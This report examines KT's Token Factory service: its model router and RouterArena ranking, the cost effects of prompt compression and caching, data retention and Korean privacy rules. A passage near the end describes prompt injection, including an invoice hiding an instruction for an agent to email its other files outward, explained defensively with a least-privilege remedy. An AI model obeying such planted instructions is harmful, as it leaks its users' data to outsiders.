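| Middle | 0.86 | $2 | 0.330 | 0.754 | 0.828 |
| Expensive | 0.93 | $10 | −0.035 | 0.737 | 0.872 |

The cheap model scores best at w = 0.5, the mid-priced one at w = 0.9 and the expensive one at w = 0.97. Adding a floor of 0.80 at w = 0.5 excludes the cheap model, and the mid-priced one then has the best score, 0.330.

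The cheap model is chosen until w reaches about 0.65, the middle one from there to about 0.92, and the expensive one only above that. A manager who set w to 0.8, expecting high quality, would never get the best model. KT's own control may use a different scale, so a customer should try several settings and check the dashboard to see which models KT used.

The floor protects against bad answers more directly than the weight does, because a model that falls below it is ruled out however much it would save. Won says the router predicts the standard each request requires, so the floor would rise for a hard request. 박 writes that the router also considers a target quality set by the company, which suggests that customers have some control over the floor.

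The list of allowed models limits how much the router can save. If a bank permits only models run in Korea, the router can choose from at most the seven that KT runs itself. If the bank also rules out the two Chinese models, at most five remain, and none may be very cheap for small jobs.

KT scores its own model, Mi:dm K 3.0 Pro, against models from other companies, and it expects to earn most of its money from the models it runs itself. There is no evidence that KT biases the scores in its own favor, but it hasn't published them. A customer that noticed a surprisingly large share of its requests going to Mi:dm could block that model for a week and compare the results.

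### Did KT's router come first on RouterArena?

The best outside check on KT's router is RouterArena, a benchmark from Rice University in Texas. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) drew its 8,400 questions from 23 existing test sets and spread them over 44 subject categories, using the system libraries use to classify books. They measured difficulty by giving every question to 42 models. A question counts as hard if at most four models got it right and as easy if at least 20 did.

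For each question, a router names one model from its own pool, and that model's answer counts as right or wrong. The main ranking combines the router's accuracy with the cost of the models it chose, in two steps:

C = (log₂ 200 − log₂ c) / (log₂ 200 − log₂ 0.0044)

S = 1.1 × A × C / (0.1 × A + C)

A is the accuracy, and c is the cost in dollars per thousand questions. C converts that cost to a scale from 0 for the most expensive model ($200) to 1 for the cheapest ($0.0044). The scale is logarithmic, so each doubling of the cost lowers C by the same amount. S is a weighted average of A and C that gives C a tenth of the weight of A. The leaderboard multiplies S by 100.

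Cost has fairly little effect on this score. A router with 75% accuracy at 50 cents per thousand questions scores 72.7. Doubling its cost to a dollar would lower the score to 71.6, but raising its accuracy to about 76.4% would make up the difference. A company with millions of routine requests a month might well refuse to pay twice as much for an accuracy gain of about 1.4 percentage points.

KT announced on 27 September 2026 that its router, listed as KT-ModelRouter, was second in this ranking. 박's article includes a picture of the leaderboard but gives no score in the text. 안 reports that at the launch of Token Factory a month later, KT said the router had come first overall, without giving a score, date or margin. "Overall" probably refers to the same ranking, because 박's September article uses the same Korean word for it. But Lu and colleagues originally decided the overall order by averaging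 six rankings, including those for speed and consistency, so a router could be first overall without being first in the ranking KT cited in September.

The claim is plausible, since KT had to climb only one place. It could have improved the router or added better models to its pool, or the entry above it could have dropped out. Until KT gives the date and score, the second-place ranking is better supported than the first-place claim.

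First place on the RouterArena leaderboard also tends not to last. RouteWorks, the team behind RouterArena, reported in an earlier update that Weave Router had taken the lead from R2-Router with a score of 74.61. By June 2026, Sqwish Router was first with 75.27, and Weave's score had fallen to 72.82. If Sqwish's score still stood in October, KT needed more than 75.27 to lead. KT's claim is now over a month old, and another router may have overtaken KT's since then.

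The gaps between adjacent ranks are often small. In June, about 1.7 points separated second place from sixth. With 8,400 questions, the margin of error on an accuracy of 75% is about 0.9 points either way, so a lead of a few tenths would mean little. A place near the top suggests that KT has built a competent router, but ranking first rather than second adds almost no further evidence of that.

### Exam questions and office work

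About 74% of RouterArena's questions are multiple choice, according to LiteLLM, a company that makes software for connecting to many models. This makes grading easy, but few employees ask an AI multiple-choice questions at work. They ask it to rewrite a notice to customers or find the risky clause in a contract, and answers to such requests can be better or worse rather than simply right or wrong.

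Lu and colleagues mention no Korean questions in their description of the set. This is a serious gap for KT's customers, since models differ in how well they handle Korean. A model that does well on English science questions may write stilted Korean business letters, and a lower-scoring Korean model might write better ones. The router could also estimate the difficulty of Korean requests less accurately if KT trained it mostly on English text. KT is better placed than most of its rivals to run a Korean test, and publishing one would be more informative for customers than the RouterArena ranking.

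The benchmark also treats each question separately, while an agent might make fifty requests in a row, each building on the last. A cheap model's mistake on the third request can ruin the remaining 47. TwinRouterBench, a 2026 benchmark listed in LLM Switchboard's *Routing research*, covers choosing a model at each step of an agent's work.

Long documents also cause problems for some routers. Lu and colleagues gave the routers 100 questions about longer texts from a separate set, and some that had done fairly well on the main set did badly.

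| Router | Accuracy, all questions | Accuracy, hard questions | Cost per 1,000 questions | Accuracy, long texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 74.0% | 27.5% | $14.02 | 71% |
| Azure (Microsoft) | 68.1% | 17.9% | $0.54 | 67% |
| vLLM-SR | 67.3% | 8.7% | $1.67 | 42% |
| CARROT | 67.2% | 9.0% | $2.06 | 25% |
| MIRT-BERT | 66.9% | 7.1% | $0.15 | 60% |

(GPT-5 is listed as a router because OpenAI built one into it. The costs are for the main set.) CARROT and MIRT-BERT scored almost the same on ordinary questions but were 35 points apart on long ones. A hundred questions is a small sample, but chance can't explain a gap that wide. Another router, RouteLLM, couldn't be tested because the part that processes the request accepts at most 8,192 tokens. KT hasn't said how much of a long request its router processes, so a law firm or an insurer may want to ask.

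KT's ranking may not apply to the models Token Factory currently offers either. Each router on RouterArena chooses from its own pool of models, so its score depends on those models as well as on the router. The score of Microsoft's router rose from 66.66 to 71.87 between the earlier update and June 2026, while its cost per thousand questions fell from 54 cents to 22. Newer and cheaper models could explain much of both changes. KT hasn't said which models its entry used or whether they match those that Token Factory's customers can choose.

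The questions are public, and RouteWorks last updated them in December 2025, so any entrant could have studied them. The rules forbid training or tuning a router on the questions, and the organisers can withdraw an entry that does. But they would have trouble catching someone who tried several versions on the questions and submitted the best. Nothing suggests that KT did this, but a private test would give stronger evidence of how well any router near the top performs.

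### How much does routing help?

In Lu and colleagues' results, MIRT-BERT, the cheapest router in the table, cost about a ninetieth as much as GPT-5 and was 7 points less accurate. CARROT and vLLM-SR each cost roughly 35% less than always using the strongest model in their own pools and lost less than 2% of that model's accuracy. NIRT-BERT only matched the accuracy of the strongest model in its pool, at nearly four times the cost. Every router performed worse than a perfect router would have with the same models, mainly because it failed to identify requests that a cheap model could handle.

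DeepSeek's chat model, one of the 42 models used to measure difficulty, got 66.9% of the questions right on its own. Six of the twelve routers did worse, MIRT-BERT tied with it, four beat it by about a point or less, and only GPT-5 was clearly ahead. Some of the weaker routers had older pools without DeepSeek's model, so better routing alone couldn't have brought them up to its score. But a company that sent every request to one good model would have matched or beaten most of the routers on accuracy. For KT's customers, a good cheap model is therefore a better baseline than the most expensive one, which makes almost any router look economical.

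LiteLLM's *Auto Routing Benchmark* tested whether routers match requests to models better than chance. LiteLLM collected answers to the same prompts from three Gemini models and had every routing method choose among these answers, so random variation in the answers couldn't favour one method. A model from another company then compared each chosen answer with the top Gemini model's answer, with no labels showing which was which. It judged each pair in both orders, and a changed verdict counted as a tie.

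LiteLLM sells a router that follows fixed rules and a semantic router that chooses by the meaning of the prompt. The semantic router significantly beat a shuffled version of its choices, which ignores the content of each prompt, but the rule-based router did not. So a router can cut the bill just by sending a good share of requests to cheap models, and a random draw would cut it about as much. A careful test of KT's router would compare it with a random draw that sends the same share of requests to each model. If the random draw did as well, the customer would know that the savings came from using cheap models, not from how the router matched models to prompts.

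LiteLLM reports much larger savings from live use. Between April and August 2026, more than 450 users sent 272,876 requests through its router and spent $11,736. LiteLLM calculates that sending everything to the top model would have cost $23,985, a saving of 51%. The saving rose from 43% in the first full month to 61% in the last as the company adjusted which models handled which work. But few companies would have sent everything to the top model, so the true saving is probably smaller.

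In another blind test, the same company had a model compare the router's answers with those of the model then in use. It rated the router's answer as good or better in 88% of 143 cases and worse in the other 17. That might be fine for drafting emails but not for checking medical claims. On 21 agent tasks, the router did as well as the alternative at 27% lower cost, though a test this small could easily miss a modest loss of quality. All of these figures come from a company that sells the router.

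### Where routers go wrong

If the router mistakes an easy request for a hard one, the customer overpays by a few cents, but if it mistakes a hard request for an easy one, the customer gets a bad answer and may not notice. The floor may not prevent the second error, because it is applied to the predicted score rather than the actual one. Suppose the cheap model in the worked example would really score 0.70 on some contract, but the router predicts 0.82. The model then clears the floor of 0.80 and is chosen at w = 0.5, with 0.385 against 0.330 for the middle model.

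Short follow-up messages are especially easy to misread. "Do the same for the second one" could refer to a spelling check or a tax calculation. LiteLLM tested the part of its router that judges difficulty on messages that depend on earlier ones. Its judgment matched the reference answer 14% of the time with no earlier messages included, 47% with one and 78% with two. Adding more made no difference. Including just two earlier messages therefore largely fixes the problem, but KT hasn't said whether its router uses any.

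The wording of a request can also affect which model the router picks. RouterArena tests this by rewriting 420 of its questions with new phrasing or heavy typing errors and checking whether the router still picks the same model. Nadir Cascade, which had the second-best main score in June, picked the same model only about a quarter of the time, while Sqwish and Weave always did. A different model may still answer correctly, and the rewritten questions are much rougher than most people's typing. But when a change in wording leads to a worse answer, the customer will find the cause hard to trace. KT's prompt compression also rewords requests, so the router's choice could depend on whether it reads a request before or after compression.

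New models are another problem because KT's method relies on testing models in advance. Until KT has tested a model, the router must either exclude it or estimate its quality from similar models. In September, 박 reported that KT still planned to build a system for adding new models flexibly. More than 500 models are planned, so customers may want to ask how many the router can choose from.

The computing cost of testing is manageable. Running 500 models on 2,000 test prompts each would produce a million answers and cost about $2,000 at the middle model's price in the worked example. Grading answers that have no single correct version takes more work. The scores also go out of date when a developer updates a model.

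One remedy is for the router to keep learning from use. OrcaRouter, a commercial router that LLM Switchboard describes, starts from scores collected in advance and then adjusts its choices according to how the answers turn out. It ranked second on RouterArena in May 2026. KT would find this harder to do because it doesn't store customers' prompts by default, so it has little real traffic to learn from.

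Switching models partway through a job can cost more than it saves. The agent in the earlier caching example pays about 6 cents for the input to each step because 90,000 of its 100,000 tokens are cached. A model at a third of the price ($1 per million input tokens) would cost 10 cents for the next step because it has none of the text cached. If the agent stayed with the cheaper model, and that model also had a 90% discount on cached text, each later step would cost about 2 cents and the switch would pay for itself after two more steps. A router that switched back and forth at every step could easily lose that saving.

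Switching models partway through a job can also make the work worse, because models differ in style and in how they call outside tools, and the second model usually receives the first one's answers without the private reasoning behind them. A router can avoid most of these problems by choosing a model at the start of a job and changing it only when it is clearly performing poorly. KT hasn't said whether its router works this way. Until it does, a cautious customer could name a fixed model for agents and long conversations and use the router for one-off jobs such as translations and summaries, where a wrong choice affects only one answer.

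## Does it cut AI costs by up to 25 percent?

Most customers' bills will probably fall by less than 25%. KT's figure adds a cut in input tokens to a cut in price, but customers also pay for output tokens, which cost more. At the prices of KT's own model, the two cuts would save about 19% on a long document with a short answer, and about 9% when the request and answer are the same length.

### What KT measured

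The 25% is a maximum from KT's own tests. 홍 and 박 quote Won Man-ho as saying that KT had internally confirmed savings of up to about 25%. KT hasn't published the requests it tested, the models it used or the average saving. If KT saved 25% on one kind of request and 5% on nineteen others, "up to 25%" would still be true.

안 reports that Kim Jun-seok, at the press conference, attributed a saving of about 20% to removing unnecessary content from the prompt and the other 5% to routing each request to the cheapest model that can handle it. Removing content reduces the number of input tokens. Routing lowers the price the customer pays, but it can increase the number of tokens because a cheaper model may need more of them for the same answer.

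Even if both percentages applied to the whole bill, they wouldn't quite add up to 25%. Routing would save 5% of the 80% left after compression, so the combined saving would be 1 − 0.80 × 0.95, or 24%. That one-point difference hardly matters because Kim gave both figures as approximate. The bigger problem is that the 20% figure for compression refers to input tokens, not the whole bill.

Press coverage blurred this further. The headline of 안's first report refers to a 25% cut in costs, but the text refers to a 25% cut in tokens. 정 (2026), in *KT, 500개 AI모델이 최적의 답 제시하는 '토큰 팩토리' 공개…독자 AI 생태계 시동*, also describes the 25% as a saving in tokens. 서울신문 attributes the whole 25% to compression, while 홍, writing for ZDNet Korea on the morning of the announcement, attributes all of it to routing.

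KT's 5% saving from routing is surprisingly small. LiteLLM calculated a 51% saving for its own users, compared with sending everything to the top model. KT may have started from a cheaper model or set its router to favour quality. A company that uses an expensive model for everything could save far more than 5%, while one that already uses a cheap model might save nothing.

### A train to Busan

KT illustrated prompt compression with a request that mentions a business trip next week and asks for a KTX (high-speed) train from Seoul to Busan on Monday morning. 홍 and 박 report that the compressed version is "next week Monday morning Seoul-Busan KTX". This shortens the Korean request from 11 words to 6.

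Most people would still understand the compressed prompt, but it leaves out some information. The business trip might matter to an assistant that knows the company's travel rules. The missing verb matters more, because the user asked the model to find a train, and a request to book one would have been compressed to the same six words. A chatbot would probably respond with a timetable either way, but an agent that can buy tickets needs to know which the user wanted.

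The short version is also less explicit about the direction of travel, because it replaces the Korean endings on the city names (*eseo* for "from" and *euro* for "to") with a hyphen. The order of the cities makes the meaning fairly clear here. In a contract, however, dropping a small word like "unless" or "except" can reverse the meaning of a clause, and readers can't recover the original meaning from the order of the remaining words.

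KT hasn't published how its compression decides what to remove. 안 reports that KT designed it for Korean, that it cuts things like repeated expressions, and that KT says answer quality stays similar. Removing repetition is fairly safe, much safer than the cuts in the train example. Some other compressors delete whole classes of words, such as articles and prepositions. LLMLingua-2, a well-known research tool, instead uses a small model trained to predict which tokens are essential.

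The train request is also a poor example of the savings. If compression removed 10 tokens from it, at 20 cents per million input tokens, a company would have to send 500,000 such requests to save a dollar. Compression saves noticeable money only on long prompts, such as those containing documents, chat histories or the instructions that agents send repeatedly.

### Does Korean use more tokens?

Korean text often uses more tokens than English, so Korean companies have more reason to want compression. A model's tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, has a fixed vocabulary of text pieces that were common in the text its developer built it from. If that text was mostly English, the vocabulary contains many whole English words, but the tokenizer has to split many Korean words into fragments.

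*VerChol* (2026) estimates the number of tokens per word for several tokenizers:

| Tokenizer | English | Korean (estimated) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.23 | 1.5 |
| Gemma 2 | 1.23 | 1.9 |
| Llama 3.1 | 1.24 | 2.3 |

These figures overstate the gap for the same message because a Korean sentence usually has fewer words than its English translation. Korean attaches to its nouns and verbs much of what English writes as separate words. In *Tokka-Bench*, a comparison of seven tokenizers across 100 languages, Gubler (2026) warns against comparing such figures between languages for similar reasons. A fairer test would count the tokens in the same documents in both languages.

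Comparing tokenizers on Korean alone avoids that problem, and the differences are still large. Switching from Llama 3.1's tokenizer to GPT-4o's would cut the tokens in a Korean text by about 35% without removing any words, a larger reduction than KT attributes to compression. All three models in the table are older than the ones KT offers, and no Korean measurements were found for the current models. Vocabulary size is not a reliable guide either, since Gubler found that how developers divide the vocabulary among languages matters more. Kimi K2, a predecessor of the Kimi K3 that KT runs, did especially well on Chinese because its developer gave Chinese a large share of the vocabulary.

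*The Token Tax* (2025) points out that the same content costs twice as much in a language that needs twice as many tokens. KT's customers can check this by entering a few typical Korean documents into the trial screen and comparing the token counts.

### From fewer tokens to a smaller bill

Suppose a request has n input tokens at price p and gets an answer of N output tokens at price P. If compression removes a share r of the input and nothing else changes, the saving as a share of the bill is:

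saving = r × p × n / (p × n + P × N)

The formula multiplies r by the input's share of the bill. Output tokens usually cost several times as much as input tokens, so the input's share of the bill is smaller than its share of the tokens. The table assumes a 20% cut in input tokens and uses OpenRouter's prices for KT's Mi:dm K 3.0 Pro, which are $0.20 per million input tokens and $0.80 per million output tokens. The column for both cuts assumes that routing then reduces the remaining bill by 5%.

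| Job | Input tokens | Output tokens | Cost of 1,000 requests | Saved by compression | Saved by both cuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step of an agent | 100,000 | 1,000 | $20.80 | 19% | 23% |
| Summary of a long document | 10,000 | 1,000 | $2.80 | 14% | 19% |
| Question with some background | 1,000 | 1,000 | $1.00 | 4% | 9% |
| Draft from a short instruction | 200 | 2,000 | $1.64 | 0.5% | 5% |

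KT's claim is closest to true for agents, which also use the most tokens. But much of an agent's input is usually cached, which considerably changes how much compression saves. Compression saves almost nothing for someone who types a short instruction and gets a two-page draft.

The saving also disappears once the output grows by a share of r × p × n / (P × N). That share is 50% for the long document but only 5% for the question with some background, where a few extra sentences would cancel the saving. Models that reason before answering make the problem worse, since developers usually bill the hidden reasoning as output.

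KT says it also reduces output tokens. 홍 and 박 describe "output token optimisation" as the second half of KT's token-saving function, but KT hasn't explained how it works or how much it saves. Kim's breakdown reaches the full 25% without it. At Mi:dm's prices, 20% less output would cut the cost of the question with some background by 16%, four times as much as 20% less input. A customer can get some of that saving without KT by telling the model to keep its answers short.

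### When compression makes answers longer

Several teams have measured how compression affects the total bill, including the cost of the answers. None tested KT's compressor, and the main benchmark study used English, so the results show what can go wrong but don't predict what KT's customers will see.

Adeyemi, Rossi and Dernoncourt (2026), in *CAVEWOMAN*, gave eight models more than 11,000 questions each, on subjects including arithmetic, science and common sense. In the mildest version of their test, a program deleted articles, prepositions, conjunctions and a few similar kinds of words from the question. On the four models with API prices, this was the average effect per question:

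| Model | Change in cost | Input tokens saved | Extra output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.6% | 15.3 | 0.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +3.1% | 15.7 | 9.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +5.1% | 15.7 | 12.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | +15.4% | 15.3 | 18.0 |

(The study's price list gives a GPT-5 version from August 2025 for the last row, so the label may be wrong.) On three of the four models, the shorter questions cost more because the models wrote longer answers. Accuracy also fell. Adeyemi and colleagues also tried leaving the question unchanged and asking for an equally clipped answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then scored about 2.7 times as high as it did with the clipped question.

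Clipping the answers also cut costs by a factor of 1.4 to 2.4 on three of the API models. The exception was GPT-5.4, where most of the cost comes from hidden reasoning that the instruction didn't shorten. The saving is partly due to the questions, which need only a number, a single letter or a yes or no. A customer who wants a polished letter can't shorten it nearly as much. Still, the result suggests that KT's unexplained output trimming could save customers more than its prompt compression.

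The input filter in this study was crude, and KT's is presumably better, but more careful methods can have the same problem. Defra's *Token optimisation*, a test by the British environment department in early 2025, compared deleting common small words with using LLMLingua-2. Both led to longer answers, which offset part of the saving. Results were better when the department left the instructions and the question intact and compressed only the material in between. The test covered just 10 prompts on one model, GPT-4, so this is weak evidence. Still, protecting the question makes sense, but KT's train example compresses it.

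A more encouraging result comes from a randomised trial on real work. Johnson and Lee (2026), in *Prompt Compression in Production Task Orchestration*, took instructions that AI agents had written for one another and assigned them at random to different levels of compression, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 answering. In four of the six groups, the compressor removed the same share of every instruction:

| Target cut in input | Average input tokens | Average output tokens | Change in cost |
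|---|---|---|---|
| None | 107 | 916 | |
| 20% | 88 | 788 | −14.1% |
| 50% | 61 | 664 | −27.9% |
| 80% | 40 | 946 | +1.8% |

The 14% lower bill in the second row does little to support KT, because the 20% cut in the input accounts for little of it. The input was only about 2% of the bill to begin with, so removing 19 tokens from it saved 0.4%. Nearly all the rest of the saving came from shorter answers. The difference in the second row also wasn't statistically significant, so it could be due to chance. The saving in the third row is more solid, but it too came almost entirely from shorter answers.

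It is hard to tell whether those shorter answers were good. Johnson and Lee measured how similar each answer was to the model's answer to the full instruction, and only 15% of the answers in the 20% group met their similarity target. A different answer can still be correct, so this doesn't prove that quality fell. But the compressor cut text off instead of choosing what to remove, and a model given only part of a task may write less because it completes less of the task.

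The trial has other weaknesses. Of 1,199 requests, 841 failed, mostly because the account ran out of credit, and the 358 that succeeded were mainly short. Johnson also works for Plexor Labs, and the instructions came from a system called Plexor. For a customer, the most useful result is that heavier compression didn't reliably save more. When 80% of the input was removed, the average bill was slightly higher than with no compression.

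### Losing the discount for repeated text

Compressing a prompt can lose the discount for cached input, which costs roughly a tenth as much as new input, according to *Silent and Costly* (2026). The discount applies only when the input exactly matches earlier text. Song (2026) found in *Cache-Aware Prompt Compression* that changing a single character at the start of the stored text was enough to lose the discount on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

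A compressor that looks at the latest question to decide what to keep will shorten the same document differently each time. To the supplier, every version is new text. For the agent in the earlier caching example, with 90,000 of its 100,000 input tokens cached, a 20% compression could have any of these effects on input costs:

| What the compressor shortens | Input cost per step |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.7 cents |
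| Only the 10,000 new tokens | 5.1 cents |
| Everything, but old text stays the same once shortened | 4.6 cents |
| Everything, differently at each step | 24 cents |

In the last row, the agent sends 20% fewer tokens and pays about four times as much. The dashboard would still show a 20% cut in tokens. (The table leaves out the extra fee that some suppliers charge for storing text in the cache, which would change the amounts slightly.)

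Song found a milder version of this in practice. In a public test with 50 customer-service tasks for an online shop, compressing the prompt afresh for every question cost 40.1% more than not compressing it. But the same method cut costs by 31% for a company assistant whose prompts began with 94,000 tokens of tool descriptions. Song's explanation is that the damage grows with the share of the cached text that the compressor changes.

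Compressing a document once and then caching the short version was the cheapest of four methods in all 16 of Song's tests on long documents. On average, it cost 49% less than caching alone. The compression in those tests removed between half and five sixths of each document, far more than KT's 20%, so KT's customers shouldn't expect savings that large. In the online shop test, the model completed 36 of the 50 tasks with this method, the same number as with no compression.

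KT hasn't said whether its compressor keeps old text unchanged from one request to the next. For agents, this could matter more than the compression rate. KT also hasn't said whether its 25% compares compressed requests with ordinary ones or with ones that already get the caching discount. Caching alone often saves more than KT promises. *Don't Break the Cache* (2026) measured savings of 10 to 45% on agent tasks with 500-token prompts, and 54 to 89% with 50,000-token prompts. A company that runs agents should get caching working first, then see whether compression adds anything.

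### How a customer could check

Customers can't calculate the saving from the compression panel on KT's dashboard alone, because the number of tokens removed doesn't account for longer answers or lost caching discounts. They need to compare total bills for the same work.

A company could take about 400 real tasks from the past month, in roughly the usual mix, and decide what counts as an acceptable answer before seeing any results. It would then run the tasks four times: with neither compression nor routing, with each alone, and with both. The two runs without routing should use the company's current model. The grader should not know which run each answer came from. Agents should complete whole jobs, because single requests would not show the caching discount or the mistakes that build up over many steps.

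The figure to compare is the total bill divided by the number of acceptable answers. Suppose that 1,000 tasks cost $100 without compression and produce 950 acceptable answers, or about 10.5 cents each. With compression, they cost $90 and produce 900, or 10 cents each. The bill falls by 10%, but the cost per acceptable answer falls by only about 5%. The company also has 50 more bad answers to deal with. If an employee spends two minutes on each, saving $10 takes 100 minutes of extra work.

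An executive at KT's rival LG U+ makes a similar point about the company's own technology, arguing that the real cost of AI is everything spent until the user's job is finished, according to 서 (2026), in *LGU+ "AI 토큰 사용량 최대 90% 절감…내년 사업 추진"*. LG U+'s maximum saving is more than 90% of tokens on some internal tasks, but its technology chief declined to give a single figure for all work because the saving depends so much on the task.

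With 400 tasks, a pass rate of 95% has a margin of error of about 2 percentage points, so the test would reveal a serious loss of quality but might not reveal a small one. The company should also check the results for each kind of work separately, because compression might be worthwhile for long, repetitive meeting transcripts but harmful for contracts, in which case the company should leave it off for contracts.

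## What happens to a customer's data?

When a company uses one of the seven models KT runs itself, its request stays in KT's Korean data centres, but KT keeps a copy of the question and the answer by default. A request to a brokered model also goes to at least one other company, possibly abroad, which may keep its own copy. At the launch, KT told reporters that it didn't store prompts unless a customer asked it to.

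### What KT promised and what it published

Won Man-ho made that statement on 27 October and added that companies could choose to have their data stored for purposes such as internal audits. 홍 and 박 report that Lee Jin-hyung promised KT would not store customer data or train on it when customers use the models KT runs itself.

Nine days later, *기업 질문 안 남긴다던 KT 토큰팩토리...공개 요금제 2종엔 ‘미저장’ 선택지 없다* (전, 2026) compared these promises with the documents on KT's website. According to KT's security guide, KT records the time, model and token count of each request for billing, and by default it also stores the full text of questions and answers for a set period. KT's privacy policy, in force since 29 October, sets that period at 30 days for prompts, conversations, answers and attached documents that contain personal data. 전 gives no storage period for text without personal data, such as a chemical formula.

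As of 5 November, customers couldn't opt out of having KT store their questions and answers. KT's table of plans listed storage-free use as "not supported" on the pay-as-you-go Standard plan and "planned" on the negotiated Enterprise plan. A developer can switch off storage in an individual request, but the service's own retention policy still applies, according to KT's developer guide. KT has promised a setting that will let administrators store and view questions and answers, which a company might want for an audit, but it hasn't given a date.

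전 is the only reporter known to have made this comparison, and the article includes no reply from KT. But it cites specific clauses and plans that a buyer can look up. Both accounts could be true if the servers running the models keep no data but the platform in front of them keeps a log. Customers would then still have reason to worry about leaks.

The promise not to train on customer data is better supported. Article 15(7) of KT's terms allows KT to use the text to improve quality or analyse errors only if the customer turns on data recording. KT's router therefore still has little traffic to learn from, even though KT stores the text.

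With text stored for thirty days, an office that sends 2,000 requests each working day would have more than 40,000 questions and answers in storage at any time. KT advises customers to remove or disguise personal and important information before sending it. This is sensible, but it takes work, and some jobs, such as answering a customer's complaint, depend on those details.

### Where brokered prompts go

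A customer can't trace everywhere a prompt goes without knowing who runs each brokered model. For models that KT reaches through OpenRouter, OpenRouter's policies at least show how the prompt might be handled.

OpenRouter itself doesn't normally store prompts or answers. The account holder can turn on logging, or let OpenRouter use the text to improve its product in return for a 1% discount. OpenRouter may also keep text that its screening flags as possible child sexual abuse material. Some of the services it connects to have a policy called "Safety Retention", which lets OpenRouter or the company running the model keep text from any request, but only to prevent abuse. OpenRouter always records details such as token counts and response times, and doesn't delete these logs on request.

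The companies that run the models vary more in what they keep. Some keep nothing, some keep text to check for abuse, and others keep it for a stated period and may train on it, according to OpenRouter. If a company's policy is unclear, OpenRouter assumes that it keeps the text and trains on it. Account holders can refuse companies that train on prompts and can require zero retention for every request, for certain models or for a single request, according to OpenRouter's *Zero Data Retention*. Even with zero retention, a company may cache repeated text in memory, because OpenRouter doesn't count that as retention.

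| Who handles the text | Self-run model | Brokered model through OpenRouter |
|---|---|---|
| KT | Stores it by default, for 30 days if it contains personal data | Apparently the same |
| OpenRouter | Doesn't receive it | Normally keeps only details such as token counts |
| Company running the model | KT itself | Keeps nothing, keeps text to check for abuse, or keeps it longer and may train on it |

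OpenRouter's zero-retention setting excludes OpenAI's own servers but still allows Microsoft's. The data rules for a GPT-6 Astra request could therefore depend on which company's servers process it. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI promises eligible API customers that it won't keep their prompts or answers after processing, but KT hasn't said whether its customers' requests qualify.

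Some model developers insist on keeping customers' text. Anthropic introduced a 30-day retention policy for business customers using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). A law firm whose clients forbid any storage might therefore be unable to use some of the strongest models, regardless of which company sells access to them.

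On this route KT, rather than the customer, holds the OpenRouter account and controls the privacy settings. KT could fairly easily let customers choose zero retention, which takes only one extra field in each request, but it hasn't announced such an option. Even with zero retention, KT would still keep its own copy for 30 days.

### Seven models for a Korea-only customer

안 reports that KT presents inference in its Korean data centres as an answer to worries about data going abroad. This applies only to the models KT runs itself, which would make up little more than 1% of a catalogue of 500. KT has named no other models that run in Korea. A foreign cloud company could be running some of the models KT brokers in a Korean data centre, but a customer would need KT to confirm this for each model.

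The administrator also has to turn on the Korea-only restriction. Without it, KT's router could send one employee's request to a model in Korea and another's to a model in the United States, without either employee choosing the country.

### What the filters can and can't catch

Blocking a model or a network address is reliable because the software only has to check a name or number against a list. If an administrator allows only the office's addresses, someone who steals an API key can't use it from home.

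Banned words are also simple to check, but people can get around them without meaning to. If a company bans the project name Hanbit, the filter won't catch a message that calls it "the March project", and it may block an innocent question about the Hanbit nuclear plant.

Filtering personal data is harder. Software can usually spot a resident registration number because it has 13 digits and begins with the person's date of birth. But a description such as "the only woman on the Daejeon sales team, who had surgery in May" could identify someone without a name or number.

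KT hasn't published how often its filters miss personal data or block harmless text. Even a good filter can produce many false alarms when most requests are harmless. In an invented example, a company sends 100,000 requests a month, of which 1,000 contain personal data, and the filter catches 95% of those while wrongly blocking 1% of the rest. It would miss 50 requests and wrongly block 990, so just over half of the blocked requests would be harmless. Employees whose requests were often blocked might go back to using private chatbot accounts.

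A company can test the filter itself by sending a few hundred invented records along with ordinary, harmless requests. If the filter catches all of 300 invented records, the company can be about 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of records like them. The harmless requests are just as important, because a filter that blocks everything would also catch all 300 records.

홍 and 박 write that the personal-data filter blocks the request or answer. Masking, which replaces a name or number with a placeholder, would be more useful for tasks such as drafting a letter to a customer. KT's cloud subsidiary has announced masking for a separate product, but masking was not among the Token Factory functions that KT demonstrated.

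KT also has a filter against prompt injection, which is text that tries to override a model's instructions. In the demonstration, the filter was meant to stop people from extracting an agent's internal instructions or getting around them. The documents an agent reads can also be dangerous. For example, a supplier's invoice could contain a hidden instruction to email the agent's other files to an outside address. The model receives its own instructions and the invoice as one stream of tokens, so it may follow the hidden instruction.

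An attacker can also keep trying. If a filter stopped 99% of attempts, 100 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of getting at least one through. Companies therefore shouldn't rely on the filter alone. An agent that reads invoices doesn't need permission to send email, and without that permission the hidden line would do much less harm.

### What Korean rules mean for different customers

Korea's Personal Information Protection Act restricts sending personal data abroad. 이강혜 (2026), a lawyer at the Seoul firm Bae, Kim & Lee, explains in *생성형 AI와 개인정보 국외이전* that a company needs a legal basis, such as separate consent from the people concerned or a recipient with an approved privacy certificate. The act also allows transfers for outsourced processing needed to carry out a contract with the person, if the company discloses the transfer. When seeking consent, the company must tell people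 what it is sending, why, to which country and for how long, and how they can refuse. The AI Framework Act, in force since early 2026, has no detailed rules on such transfers.

이강혜 warns companies to look for chains of subcontractors, since an AI supplier may pass data on to a cloud company or a model developer. Token Factory's brokered route is such a chain. A customer can't tell people which country their data will go to unless KT discloses who runs the model, and the country could change from one request to the next because OpenRouter switches suppliers during an outage. Models that KT runs itself avoid this problem, though the customer still needs a lawful reason to put someone's data into a prompt.

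**A bank** is also subject to network separation, a financial rule that keeps internal systems apart from the internet. The Financial Services Commission began relaxing the rule for generative AI in August 2024, at first through case-by-case exemptions, so a bank should check the current conditions with the regulator. KT plans to supply banks mainly with its self-run models, and it can offer a leased line instead of an internet connection. But running a model in Korea doesn't by itself satisfy the rule, because the bank's text still leaves its own network. The bank would also want its contract to cover the 30-day storage.

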